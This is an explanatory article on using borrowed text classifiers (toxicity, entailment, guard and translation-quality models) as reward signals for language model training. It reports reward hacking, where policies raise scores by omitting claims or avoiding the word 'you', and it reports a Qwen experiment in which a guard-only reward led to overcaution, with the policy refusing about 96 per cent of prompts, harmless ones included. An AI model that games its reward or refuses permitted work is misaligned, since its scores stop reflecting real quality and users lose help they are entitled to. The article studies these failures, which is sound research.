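# Failure modes of off-the-shelf classifiers used as reward signals

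## From classifier to reward signal

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. Websites use classifiers to pick out abusive comments, and shops use them to separate happy reviews from angry ones. Most are neural networks trained on examples that people labelled by hand. A generative language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers who want such a model to be less abusive, or to translate more accurately, have to judge far more outputs than people could read. They can run the outputs through an existing classifier, then select the ones that score well or train the model to produce more like them.

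When developers use a classifier's score as a reward signal, training or selection tries to raise that score for each output. The model they are optimizing is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A borrowed classifier is one built for another purpose that developers reuse, unchanged, as an optimization target. The best documented example is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, its purpose was to help platforms predict how other people in a conversation would perceive a comment. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, recalled in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that the team had humans talking to each other in mind. Developers later applied the service to their own language models. This risks over-optimization,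 in which the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to represent stops improving or declines.

### What a classifier puts out

Take a classifier with two categories, toxic and not toxic. Its last layer computes one unbounded number, the log-odds, which is positive when "toxic" is the likelier category and negative when it is not. A fixed formula squeezes the log-odds z into a probability p between 0 and 1:

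p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), or equivalently z = log(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, log-odds of 2 to 0.88, 4 to 0.98 and 8 to 0.9997. Anyone who needs a decision then sets a probability threshold, often 0.5, labels every text above it as toxic, and keeps only the label.

Translation metrics work a little differently because translation quality has no natural categories. CometKiwi is a quality estimation model, so it rates a translation without a human reference translation. According to *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026), the model converts the source sentence and the translation into vectors, combines them, and passes the result through a small network that outputs one score. That network was trained to predict ratings from human judges.

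Developers have based rewards on all these outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a small classifier on Amazon reviews, then rewarded a language model for continuing passages from books in ways that raised the log-odds of "positive review". A tutorial in the *TRL documentation*, Hugging Face's manual for an open-source library for this kind of training, does nearly the same with film reviews. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used a probability, Perspective's score, which runs from 0 for harmless to 1 for toxic. The reward was 1 minus that score.

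Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text follows from another. They rewarded each summary with the logarithm of the probability that it followed from its article. Qwen (2025) instead based the reward on labels from its guard model, which classifies prompts and replies as "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The policy received a reward of 1 if the guard model labeled both its reasoning and its final answer "safe", and 0 if it labeled either one "controversial" or "unsafe".

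The form in which a classifier's output is used as a reward affects which improvements training responds to. Suppose the classifier gives two outputs probabilities of 0.98 and 0.9997 of belonging to the wanted category. On the log-odds scale, the second earns about twice the reward of the first. On the probability scale, their rewards differ by less than 0.02, and a thresholded label gives them the same reward. The logarithm of the probability has a maximum of zero and changes little near it, but drops steeply as the probability approaches zero. A policy trained on this reward therefore gains most by improving its worst outputs.

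### Routes from a score to a changed model

A score has no effect until developers select or train for it, and its effect then depends on how hard they do so, which is the optimization pressure. The routes below run roughly from the weakest pressure to the strongest, but steering with a heavy weight can apply more pressure than a cautious reinforcement learning run.

Filtering training data is among the gentlest ways to use a classifier in training. Developers score the text and drop whatever the classifier flags before the model trains on it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and counted 29 in which it was used to filter pre-training data. For one of their comparison systems, Roit and colleagues filtered a set of news summaries with their entailment model, keeping 60 per cent. For another, they kept every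 example and prefixed each article with a phrase marking whether its summary followed from it, so that they could later ask for faithful summaries. With both methods, the policy learns only from text that already existed. Text that fools the classifier may slip through, but training does not generate more like it.

In best-of-n, developers sample n outputs from the policy for the same prompt and keep the one with the highest score, whereas a filter accepts any text that scores above a threshold. The selection pressure is still limited, because an output can win only if it is among the n samples. Best-of-n can therefore make an output at most n times as likely as before. If the model writes some odd, high-scoring sentence once in a million attempts, best-of-16 will return it at most 16 times in a million.

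Steering acts earlier, while the text is being generated. Before each token, the language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a steering method shifts those probabilities towards continuations that the classifier favours. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) describe several variants in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*. GeDi uses a second language model and Bayes' rule to compute class probabilities for all possible next tokens, while PPLM adjusts the main model's internal representations with gradients from a small classifier. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) describes steering with a toxicity predictor trained on two million comments from a Jigsaw competition, where a weight controls the predictor's influence. Steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but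 the small shifts accumulate from token to token and can lead to text that the unsteered model would hardly ever write.

Developers can make the change permanent by scoring a pool of examples, keeping the best, and fine-tuning the model on those alone. *Improving Translation Quality by Selecting Better Data for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies this method to existing translation pairs. Several scorers, including CometKiwi, each select a top subset, and a language model with about seven billion parameters trains on each subset in turn. The pool can also be the policy's own outputs, in which case a round of fine-tuning teaches the policy to write in one attempt what best-of-n found by sampling many times. The next round starts from the improved policy, so the ceiling on best-of-n no longer applies to the process as a whole.

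Reinforcement learning turns those rounds into a continuous loop. The policy generates outputs, the classifier scores them, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Ziegler and colleagues ran this loop for two million outputs per training run. A version now common in translation research compares outputs in groups. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) had the policy produce several candidate translations of each sentence. They subtracted the group's average reward from each candidate's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. The update therefore favors candidates that score above their group's average, however good or bad the group is. Because of the division, a group whose scores differ by hundredths changes the policy about as much as one whose scores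 differ by tenths.

### The objective with a KL penalty

Left alone, this loop has an unattractive destination. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest expected reward is one that always writes the single top-scoring text. That holds even if the reward is a perfect measure of what people want, because nothing in it values variety. The usual remedy is to maximize

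E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy, starting model)

Here x is a prompt, y is an output that the policy writes for it, and r(x, y) is the reward signal. The first term is the average reward over prompts and outputs, and it pulls the policy towards whatever the classifier scores highly. The second is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of

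log( probability of y under the policy / probability of y under the starting model )

It equals zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy comes to favour texts that the starting model rarely wrote. The coefficient β sets the exchange rate between the two terms. A large β keeps the policy close to home, and a small one lets it travel far for a little extra reward. (The optimum has an exact form, in which each output's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.)

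The effect of β depends on the form of the score. If the policy writes some output ten times as often as the starting model did, the logarithm of the ratio is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.23. When the reward is a probability, that is nearly a quarter of its range. When the reward is log-odds, a rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.56 offsets it. A developer who copies β from another project but uses a different output of the classifier has set a very different level of optimization pressure, probably without meaning to.

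Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied. It also keeps them coherent and on topic, which a sentiment score doesn't measure, by holding the policy close to a competent language model. Finally, it keeps the policy within the range of text where the reward is valid, but this reason applies poorly to borrowed classifiers. When Ziegler and colleagues trained reward models from human preferences, they began with samples from the starting model, so the reward models had been trained on text near the starting model. The penalty measures distance from the starting model, not from the text a borrowed classifier was trained on. If that classifier was trained on film reviews and the starting model writes legal advice, the policy is outside the valid range even if it never changes.

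### Why developers borrow

Human labels are expensive, and training a reward model from scratch takes many of them. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 human comparisons for their summarization models. Roit and colleagues chose an entailment model partly to avoid this expense, since human feedback must be collected again for each new task and entailment models were already available. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) adds another reason why classifiers of all kinds are reused: good datasets are hard to build, and researchers get little credit for building them.

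Using an existing classifier as the reward can also remove the need for reference texts. Older rewards for summarization and translation measured how closely an output matched a human-written one. An entailment model instead compares a summary with the article. For translation, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues needed only sentences in the source language, so their method can be used for languages with few existing translations.

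Classifiers are also much faster than people. A person who spent one minute on each of two million outputs would need about seventeen working years. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective answered in about 100 milliseconds, was free, and accepted raw text. Its popularity became another reason to use it, because results were easy to compare with other people's. Downloading a classifier is even simpler, and a detoxification tutorial in Hugging Face's *trl documentation* uses a ready-made hate-speech classifier as its reward.

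The table lists the main kinds. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022), which describes the training of Perspective's multilingual version, is the source for the Perspective entry.

| Kind | What it was built for | What text it was trained on | What it has been made to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier (Perspective API) | Helping moderators, commenters and readers deal with abusive comments | Online comments; 38 million records with human labels, derived from the service's own traffic (Lees and colleagues) | Low-toxicity continuations of web sentences (Wu and colleagues) |
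| Sentiment classifier | Telling positive reviews from negative ones | Amazon reviews; IMDB film reviews | Cheerful continuations of book passages (Ziegler and colleagues); positive text from a language model (Hugging Face) |
| Entailment model | Deciding whether one text follows from another | ANLI, a public dataset of paired statements | Summaries that their source article supports (Roit and colleagues) |
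| Guard model (Qwen3Guard) | Screening prompts and replies in AI systems | 1.19 million prompts and replies, some labelled by people and some synthetic | Safe reasoning and safe answers (Qwen) |
| Quality estimation model (CometKiwi) | Rating translations without a reference | Translations with human quality ratings | Translations from a multilingual model, in equal parts with a sentence-similarity score (Garcia-Estrada and colleagues) |

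### Degrees of borrowing

The cases in the table differ in how far they depart from the classifier's original use. This depends on how much the text under optimization differs from the text the classifier trained on (domain shift) and how much the developer's goal differs from the construct, the property the classifier's makers set out to measure.

CometKiwi scores low on both counts when it trains a translator. It was built to rate translations, and it still does. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) notes that the related metric COMET learned from human judgments gathered at past WMT shared tasks. These are recurring contests between translation systems, so the training text also came from machines. The only change is in the metric's role, from measuring finished systems to shaping one during training. That change still matters, because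 nobody who entered those contests had optimized a model against the metric for thousands of steps. A guard model that trains a chatbot is in a similar position. Entailment models are further from their original use. Roit and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets behind them are not specific to summarization, though they cite earlier work in which such models detected unsupported summaries well.

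Using a comment-moderation classifier to train a chatbot takes it far from both its training text and its intended use. It was trained on comments people wrote to each other under articles and in forums, while a chatbot responds to one user's request. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists the intended uses as giving feedback to commenters, helping moderators review comments, and letting readers filter them. According to *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, the service's model card lists fully automated moderation as a use to avoid, and that is much closer to the intended uses than training a chatbot is. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that their reward model had not been trained on outputs from their policy.

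Some projects borrow the labelled data but not the classifier. Faal and colleagues trained their own classifier on Jigsaw's roughly 1.8 million labelled comments and designed it to reduce bias against social identities. The approach furthest from borrowing is to retrain the reward model while the policy is being trained. In their summarization work, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting human judgments on the policy's latest outputs and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run so that it would keep up with changes in those outputs.

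### What a borrower does not control

An off-the-shelf classifier comes with its own definition of what it detects. Perspective counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion, and users cannot change that definition. Some newer guard models, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, take a written policy as part of their input, so developers can supply their own definition. Changing the policy does not change the models' training data or the tendencies they learned from it. Hartmann and colleagues found no documentation of who labelled Perspective's training data or how they did it, so users cannot trace its tendencies to their source.

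Classifiers also work on a fixed unit of text. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of any input, a limit missing from its published documentation. Anything a policy writes past that point has no effect on its reward. An entailment model is meant for complete, grammatical statements, so Roit and colleagues gave no entailment reward until the last token of a summary. Wu and colleagues wanted feedback after every sentence, so they scored the text with and without the newest sentence and rewarded the difference.

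A reward signal also inherits the scale of the classifier's scores. Jigsaw normalized Perspective's scores against a set that was half toxic and half harmless, which few real collections of text are. A score of 0.7 therefore does not measure severity or the share of readers who would object, yet researchers often used 0.7 as a cut-off without giving a reason.

Finally, the owner can change the classifier or withdraw it. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users fixed version numbers or a log of changes. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* repeats its toxicity evaluation with an openly downloadable classifier for this reason. According to Hartmann and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation service carries the same risk because the model may change while its name stays the same. Downloaded weights don't change, but they also never learn new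 slang or slurs. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and rules out direct help with migration. After that, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to rerun a training run that used Perspective as the reward.

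## Labels defined for another purpose

A classifier's published accuracy measures how often its output matches labels that annotators produced by following its makers' instructions. Someone who uses the classifier as a reward signal may want different judgments, and the published accuracy doesn't measure how well the classifier makes them.

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) tested Perspective on several datasets. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Perspective reached 0.974 on Civil Comments, an archive of news-site comments that Jigsaw had crowd workers label for toxicity. It reached 0.664 on HateCheck, a suite of short test cases for hate speech detectors. Toxicity covers rude language aimed at anyone, whereas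 hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as their religion. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because HateCheck's cases are difficult by design and a toxicity model that Goyal and colleagues trained on far less data reached 0.746. Even so, a developer who wanted less hate speech and knew only the Civil Comments result would have expected Perspective to do far better than it did on HateCheck.

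### From silenced people to a toxicity score

Developers who build a classifier to address a concern write a definition, turn it into instructions for annotators, collect labels and train a model on them. The meaning of the classifier's score can shift away from the original concern at each of these steps, as it did with Perspective.

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between its developers and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The developers concluded that abuse stops people from expressing themselves or makes them give up on conversations. They cited a Pew survey in which 27 per cent of American internet users had decided against posting something after seeing someone harassed.

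Jigsaw turned this concern about silencing into the definition on Perspective API's website, under which a toxic comment is both rude and likely to make someone leave. Silencing happens to a particular person, often through many messages, but the definition treats it as a property of one piece of text. The definition also relies on the claim that rude comments make people leave, although the same insult can drive one reader away and draw another in. As evidence against this claim, Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there.

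The meaning of "toxic" changed again in the instructions for annotators. Jigsaw published these for its early English model but did not say who the annotators were. According to Rieder and Skop, crowd workers were told to call a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". The published definition requires both conditions, but the annotators could apply either one. Greeting an old friend with a swear word is rude but drives nobody away, so it is toxic under the instructions but not under the definition. A polite message that mentions the reader's home address may well drive her away without being rude, so it too is toxic only under the instructions. A developer who trains a model for low Perspective scores penalizes both kinds of comment, even if the website led them to expect otherwise.

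At least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label. The workers didn't see the surrounding conversation, so they had to guess how an unspecified reader would react without knowing the context. Jigsaw's *Research* page summarizes a study in which context made some posts seem more toxic and others less, enough to change a significant subset of labels. A chatbot's reply "Yes, go ahead" is harmless after a question about repainting a kitchen and dangerous after one about doubling a dose of heart medicine, but a classifier that receives only the reply must give both the same score. Supplying the missing text may not be enough, since the same study found that context did not appear to improve toxicity classifiers.

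Combining ratings also hides who disagreed. Goyal and colleagues collected 382,500 ratings of 25,500 comments from three groups of annotators: LGBTQ people, African Americans, and a control group who were neither. Four of the five control raters called the comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. Across all the comments, the LGBTQ group's toxicity ratings differed significantly from the control group's, while the African American group's did not. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a survey of 17,280 people by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, found that those who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic. Perspective was meant to protect these people, but a majority of average raters can outvote them when ratings are combined.

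The score estimates how likely a reader is to perceive a comment as toxic. It was developed without any data on whether people left a discussion. The classifier can be excellent at predicting perceived rudeness and still be a poor guide to what a chatbot's developers care about. For example, a courteous reply that recommends a lethal dose would earn nearly the full reward, and that score would be correct according to the classifier's labels.

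Jigsaw derived Perspective's second family of scores from an even narrower source, 16 million comments that moderators at the *New York Times* had handled since 2007. One score, "likely to reject", predicts whether those moderators would have rejected a comment, and others predict their reasons, such as "incoherent" or "unsubstantial". Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the paper, told Rieder and Skop that the tags would have been finer if anyone had known what they were for. Most rejected comments had only one tag, "inflammatory". The tags worked well enough for running a comment section, but a model rewarded on these scores would learn to write comments that the paper's moderators would have approved.

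### Political incivility on Twitter

Researchers often use Perspective's toxicity score to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, and some never mention that these differ from toxicity. In *Incivility or Invalidity?* (2025), Gervais, Dye and Chin compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human coders' judgments of political incivility in the same tweets. Perspective's highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

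F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged tweets that really are uncivil. Recall is the share of uncivil tweets that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls towards 0 if either precision or recall does. An F1 of 0.33 could mean that both are about a third. For every 100 uncivil tweets, the classifier would then catch 33, miss 67 and wrongly flag about 66 civil ones. It could also mean that the classifier caught all 100 and wrongly flagged 400 civil ones. Either way, the classifier makes about four mistakes for every correct detection, and no other threshold gave a better F1.

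This is a poor result, but a high F1 is hard to achieve when the target is uncommon. A threshold of zero flags every tweet, which gives a recall of 1, a precision equal to the share b of tweets that are uncivil, and an F1 of 2b/(1 + b). Since no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33, b can't have been more than about a fifth. With so few uncivil tweets, a classifier can rank them above most civil ones and still have a low F1. So the scores may well be related to incivility, but much too loosely for a low score to count as evidence of civil speech.

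When toxicity scores are only loosely related to incivility, optimizing for low scores weakens the relation further. Many people would call a legislator uncivil for questioning an opponent's loyalty in formal language, but few would for swearing about the traffic. Training a policy for low toxicity scores strongly discourages the swearing but does little to discourage the accusation. The score would improve with every step, even though incivility might not change.

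### Guard models and whose policy they follow

Guard models may still have this problem because, although their makers begin with an explicit safety policy, the policies differ. The policy for Qwen's guard model, Qwen3Guard, covers violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics and copyright. For prompts, it also covers attempts to override a model's instructions. Content is "unsafe" if it is harmful in most situations, and "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on the context or the application.

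The way Qwen produced "controversial" labels doesn't quite match the written definition, which is about applications with different standards. Few examples in the training data carried the label, so Qwen created more. It split the data in half and trained two models on each half, varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples to make one model strict and the other lenient. Each pair then labelled the half it hadn't been trained on, and any text the two models disagreed on was labelled "controversial". The label therefore mostly indicates that a text lay near the boundary between safe and unsafe in Qwen's own data, which can happen simply because the text is unusual or badly worded.

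Anyone who uses Qwen3Guard for a yes-or-no decision has to count the controversial class as either safe or unsafe. The table gives the four-billion-parameter version's F1 scores on five sets of user prompts, before a final round of training to clean up its labels.

| Prompt dataset | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 67.9 | 80.2 |
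| WildGuardTest | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 90.9 | 75.3 |

Both columns use the same output from the same model. Only the name of the middle class has changed, yet F1 rises by almost 15 points on ToxicChat and falls by more than 15 on Aegis. The finished model shows nearly the same pattern, going from 69.5 to 82.8 on ToxicChat and from 90.8 to 76.3 on Aegis. The people who labelled ToxicChat were more permissive than those who labelled Aegis. A developer who tested the guard model on only one of these datasets would conclude that one setting was clearly better, and would in effect adopt that dataset's policy.

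These figures are for prompts, whereas a reward usually scores replies. On Qwen's seven sets of replies, the choice of setting matters less, with a difference of about seven points on SafeRLHF and roughly four points or less on the others. Qwen suggests that some datasets let borderline prompts through on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, while others try to block them, which would explain why policies differ less on replies.

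A small difference in F1 can still produce a large difference in a trained model, because F1 averages the contested cases with many easy ones and training does not. If the reward is 1 for safe replies and 0 for all others, with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, then counting controversial replies as unsafe makes the probability of a controversial reply relative to a safe one exp(1/0.1), or about 22,000, times lower in the optimal policy than in the starting model. Counting them as safe leaves this ratio unchanged. Actual training stops short of the optimum but pushes in the same direction. A model trained with controversial replies counted as unsafe would learn to avoid disputed subjects or handle them in a way the guard model labels safe. A model trained with them counted as safe would have no reason to treat disputed replies differently from innocuous ones.

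Switching to another guard model also means switching policies. In Qwen's comparison, ShieldGemma, a guard model with nine billion parameters, outscores PolyGuard on the OpenAI Moderation prompts, 82.1 to 74.1, but scores lower on Aegis, 70.3 to 90.3. The gap is widest on 1,412 Chinese prompts that Qwen built around politically sensitive topics. Qwen's largest guard model scores 88.6 on them when its "controversial" label counts as unsafe, while Llama Guard 4 scores 18.9 and NemoGuard 5.7. The other models were not built to Qwen's policy, so their low scores don't show that they were badly made. That policy forbids spreading false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, and somebody had to decide what was false. A developer who uses Qwen3Guard to make a chatbot less violent also adopts those decisions.

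### Sentence pairs and whole summaries

Someone training a summarizer wants each summary to follow from its article, and entailment models were built to judge this kind of relation. But the texts they were trained on differ, mainly in length. Most entailment datasets pair a premise of a sentence or two with a one-sentence hypothesis, often written for the dataset by a crowd worker. ANLI, the dataset used for Roit and colleagues' reward, has short paragraphs as premises. A news article has dozens of sentences, and a single sentence of the summary may combine facts from several of them.

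In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (2019), Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether entailment models could identify correct summaries. They used 373 cases, each with a sentence from a news article and two summary sentences, one correct and one incorrect. An entailment model should score the correct sentence higher, and guessing would get half the cases wrong. The best of five models, ESIM, scored the incorrect sentence higher in 32.4 per cent of cases. BERT did so in 35.9 per cent, although it did better than ESIM on standard entailment tests, so better performance on the original task did not mean better performance on the new one. Falke and colleagues also used the models to choose among alternative summaries of the same article, which is a form of best-of-n, and concluded that off-the-shelf entailment models were not yet accurate enough for this use.

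The models of 2019 were weak by later standards, but part of the trouble lay in how people used them. In *SummaC* (2022), Laban, Schnabel and colleagues argued that earlier work had failed because it gave whole documents to models that had learned from sentences. Their remedy was to split both texts. In the simplest version, an entailment model scores every pairing of an article sentence dᵢ with a summary sentence sⱼ. Each summary sentence keeps the score of its best match, and the summary's score is the average over its N sentences:

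score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ P(dᵢ entails sⱼ)

A second version replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses the whole distribution of scores for each summary sentence. Across six datasets, it reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4 per cent, about five points better than earlier methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent.

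Much of the earlier failure therefore came from the unit of text and was fairly easy to repair, but the repair creates new problems when the score becomes a reward. If an article names the mayor in one paragraph and reports in another that "she" has resigned, no single sentence entails that the mayor resigned, so a correct summary loses reward. Averaging also weakens the penalty for invented content. In a ten-sentence summary, one invented sentence lowers the score by at most a tenth, and a policy can shrink that loss further by adding sentences that are easy to support.

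Later factuality classifiers relied less on borrowed entailment data. *AlignScore* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trained one model on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including question answering and fact verification, and compared each sentence of a summary with longer chunks of the article. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) used synthetic examples in which checking one sentence required several facts from the source. Its 770-million-parameter model matched GPT-4's accuracy on a collection of fact-checking datasets at about one four-hundredth of the cost. Such classifiers suit summaries much better than the models that Falke and colleagues tested, but they still measure only whether a given document supports the summary. A fully supported summary can repeat the article's errors or mislead by leaving out its main finding.

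### Writing the definition into the prompt

There is an obvious reply to all this. If the fault lies in somebody else's definition, developers can use a classifier that accepts their own, as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma do. A general language model will also accept one. Gallego (2023), in *ZYN*, built a reward out of nothing more than a yes-or-no question. A language model, Flan-T5, received a generated text followed by a question such as "Is this movie review positive?" Gallego took the unbounded scores v that the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as the next word and set the reward to

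r = e^(v_Yes) / (e^(v_Yes) + e^(v_No))

(An earlier attempt that rewarded only the score for "Yes" collapsed because training also raised the score for "No".) A developer can specify almost any construct with a short yes-or-no question. In one experiment, Gallego asked Flan-T5 whether a film review sounded professional, and training raised the average reward from 0.58 to 0.80. One review that earned 0.96 praised a film for having "quite a deal of skill development". To check the rewards, Gallego had a larger model, GPT-3.5, rate the same texts. The rank correlation between the ratings and the rewards was 0.53 for professional tone, 0.69 for reviews about boring characters and 0.68 for reviews about thrilling plots. The question did not define "professional", so the reward depended on what Flan-T5 had learned about the word. To reduce toxicity, Gallego likewise asked whether a text contained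 "toxic speech" without defining the term.

Longer instructions and far better models reduce this problem without removing it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, gave current language models the same question and definitions that the Civil Comments raters had used, and compared their answers with the raters' on 1.25 million comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 called 22 per cent of the comments toxic, while the raters called 7.6 per cent toxic. Much of the excess depended on the word "you". Among comments that most raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12 per cent of those without a "you" and 51 per cent of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6 and 10 per cent. All seven language models in the study flagged comments containing "you" too often, even though they had been given the raters' definitions.

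A classifier's error does more damage to a reward than its size suggests when it depends on a feature the policy can change. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless texts and correctly flags 80 per cent of toxic ones, regardless of what else they contain. With a penalty of 1 for each flag, a harmless text has an expected penalty of 0.1 and a toxic one 0.8, so training still discourages toxic text, but more weakly than a perfect classifier would. If the rate of false alarms instead rises with the number of times a text addresses the reader, the policy can also lower its penalty by dropping the word "you", without making the text any less toxic.

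Overall agreement with human labels doesn't reveal such errors. Yue and Vance compared Haiku with Gemma, an open model, after setting both to flag as many comments as the raters did. Haiku agreed with the raters more than Gemma did, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.31 against 0.26. But "you" appears more often in replies deep in a thread, and toxicity rose with depth according to Haiku's labels, while it fell according to the raters' and Gemma's. The distortion grew when Haiku was also given the comment that each reply was answering.

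Haiku showed the same bias on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, even with a question worded for each forum, but not in dialogues between people and chatbots. The lack of bias in those dialogues is good news for anyone training a chatbot, but nobody could have predicted it from the prompt's wording. A prompt is also easy to change without telling anyone. Hartmann and colleagues note that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions, so two projects that report using the same guard model may have rewarded different things.

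## Rewards that can be earned by saying less

A moderation classifier checks people's comments for one kind of fault. It passes a dull comment that contains no abuse, and this does the forum no harm. When the same verdict is used as a reward, a policy can avoid the fault by leaving out anything that might contain it, even to the point of giving a blank reply, which has no insults or false claims in it.

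A policy that can't make its claims more accurate can still raise its reward by making fewer of them, starting with the doubtful ones. Suppose a summary makes k claims, and the source article supports each one with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that the summary contains no unsupported claim is then q^k. If q is 0.95, this probability is 0.60 for ten claims, 0.77 for five and 0.95 for one. Dropping claims improves the writing up to a point. Past that point, readers lose information they wanted, but the reward keeps rising because it doesn't measure what the summary omits.

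### A guard model as the only reward

Qwen tested using a guard model as the only source of reward. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model that can either reason at length before it answers ("thinking") or answer at once. For training, Qwen used only harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of requests. Some were plain, and others were disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The policy wrote eight replies to each prompt. Qwen dropped the prompts whose replies were all safe or all unsafe, since they gave training nothing to compare, and kept 13,700 samples with thinking and 6,700 without.

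The guard-only reward was the all-or-nothing one described earlier, worth 1 only when Qwen3Guard labelled both the reasoning and the answer "safe". The hybrid reward added a helpfulness score h from a separate reward model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

r = min(−10, h) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
r = min(−5, h) if the answer is a refusal
r = h otherwise

Qwen3Guard also supplied the refusal labels. For the evaluation, Qwen used two judges that had not been involved in training: Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, and WildGuard, another developer's guard model. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. All figures in the table are percentages. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers in open-ended conversation, AIME 2025 tests mathematics, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

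| Policy | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals | Arena-Hard | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, untrained | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 |
| Thinking off, guard-only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 |
| Thinking off, hybrid | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 |
| Thinking on, untrained | 59.0 | 43.8 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 |
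| Thinking on, guard-only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 |
| Thinking on, hybrid | 97.4 | 83.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 |

With the guard-only reward, the policy became almost perfectly safe by refusing almost everything. Its refusal rate with thinking off was 96.6 per cent. Refusing a harmful request is often fine, and Qwen doesn't specify whether the rate covers the whole test set or only the harmless prompts. But even if it covers all 2,210 prompts, refusing every harmful one accounts for only 90.5 per cent, so the policy must also have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts.

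The guard-only formula gives a refusal and a safe, useful answer the same reward of 1, but training probably favours refusal because it earns that reward more reliably. Training changes a policy's general habits, and if a fraction u of its attempts to answer are unsafe, attempting earns 1 − u on average while refusing earns 1. Under the hybrid reward, if a safe answer gets a helpfulness score of 0, attempting earns −10u on average and refusing earns −5, so attempting earns more as long as fewer than half the attempts are unsafe.

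Only the refusal rate revealed the failure. The two safety scores looked excellent, and scores on ordinary benchmarks changed little. With thinking off, the guard-only policy gained 0.4 points in mathematics and lost 0.6 in programming, presumably because such problems are very different from the prompts it had learned to refuse. Its Arena-Hard score fell by one point.

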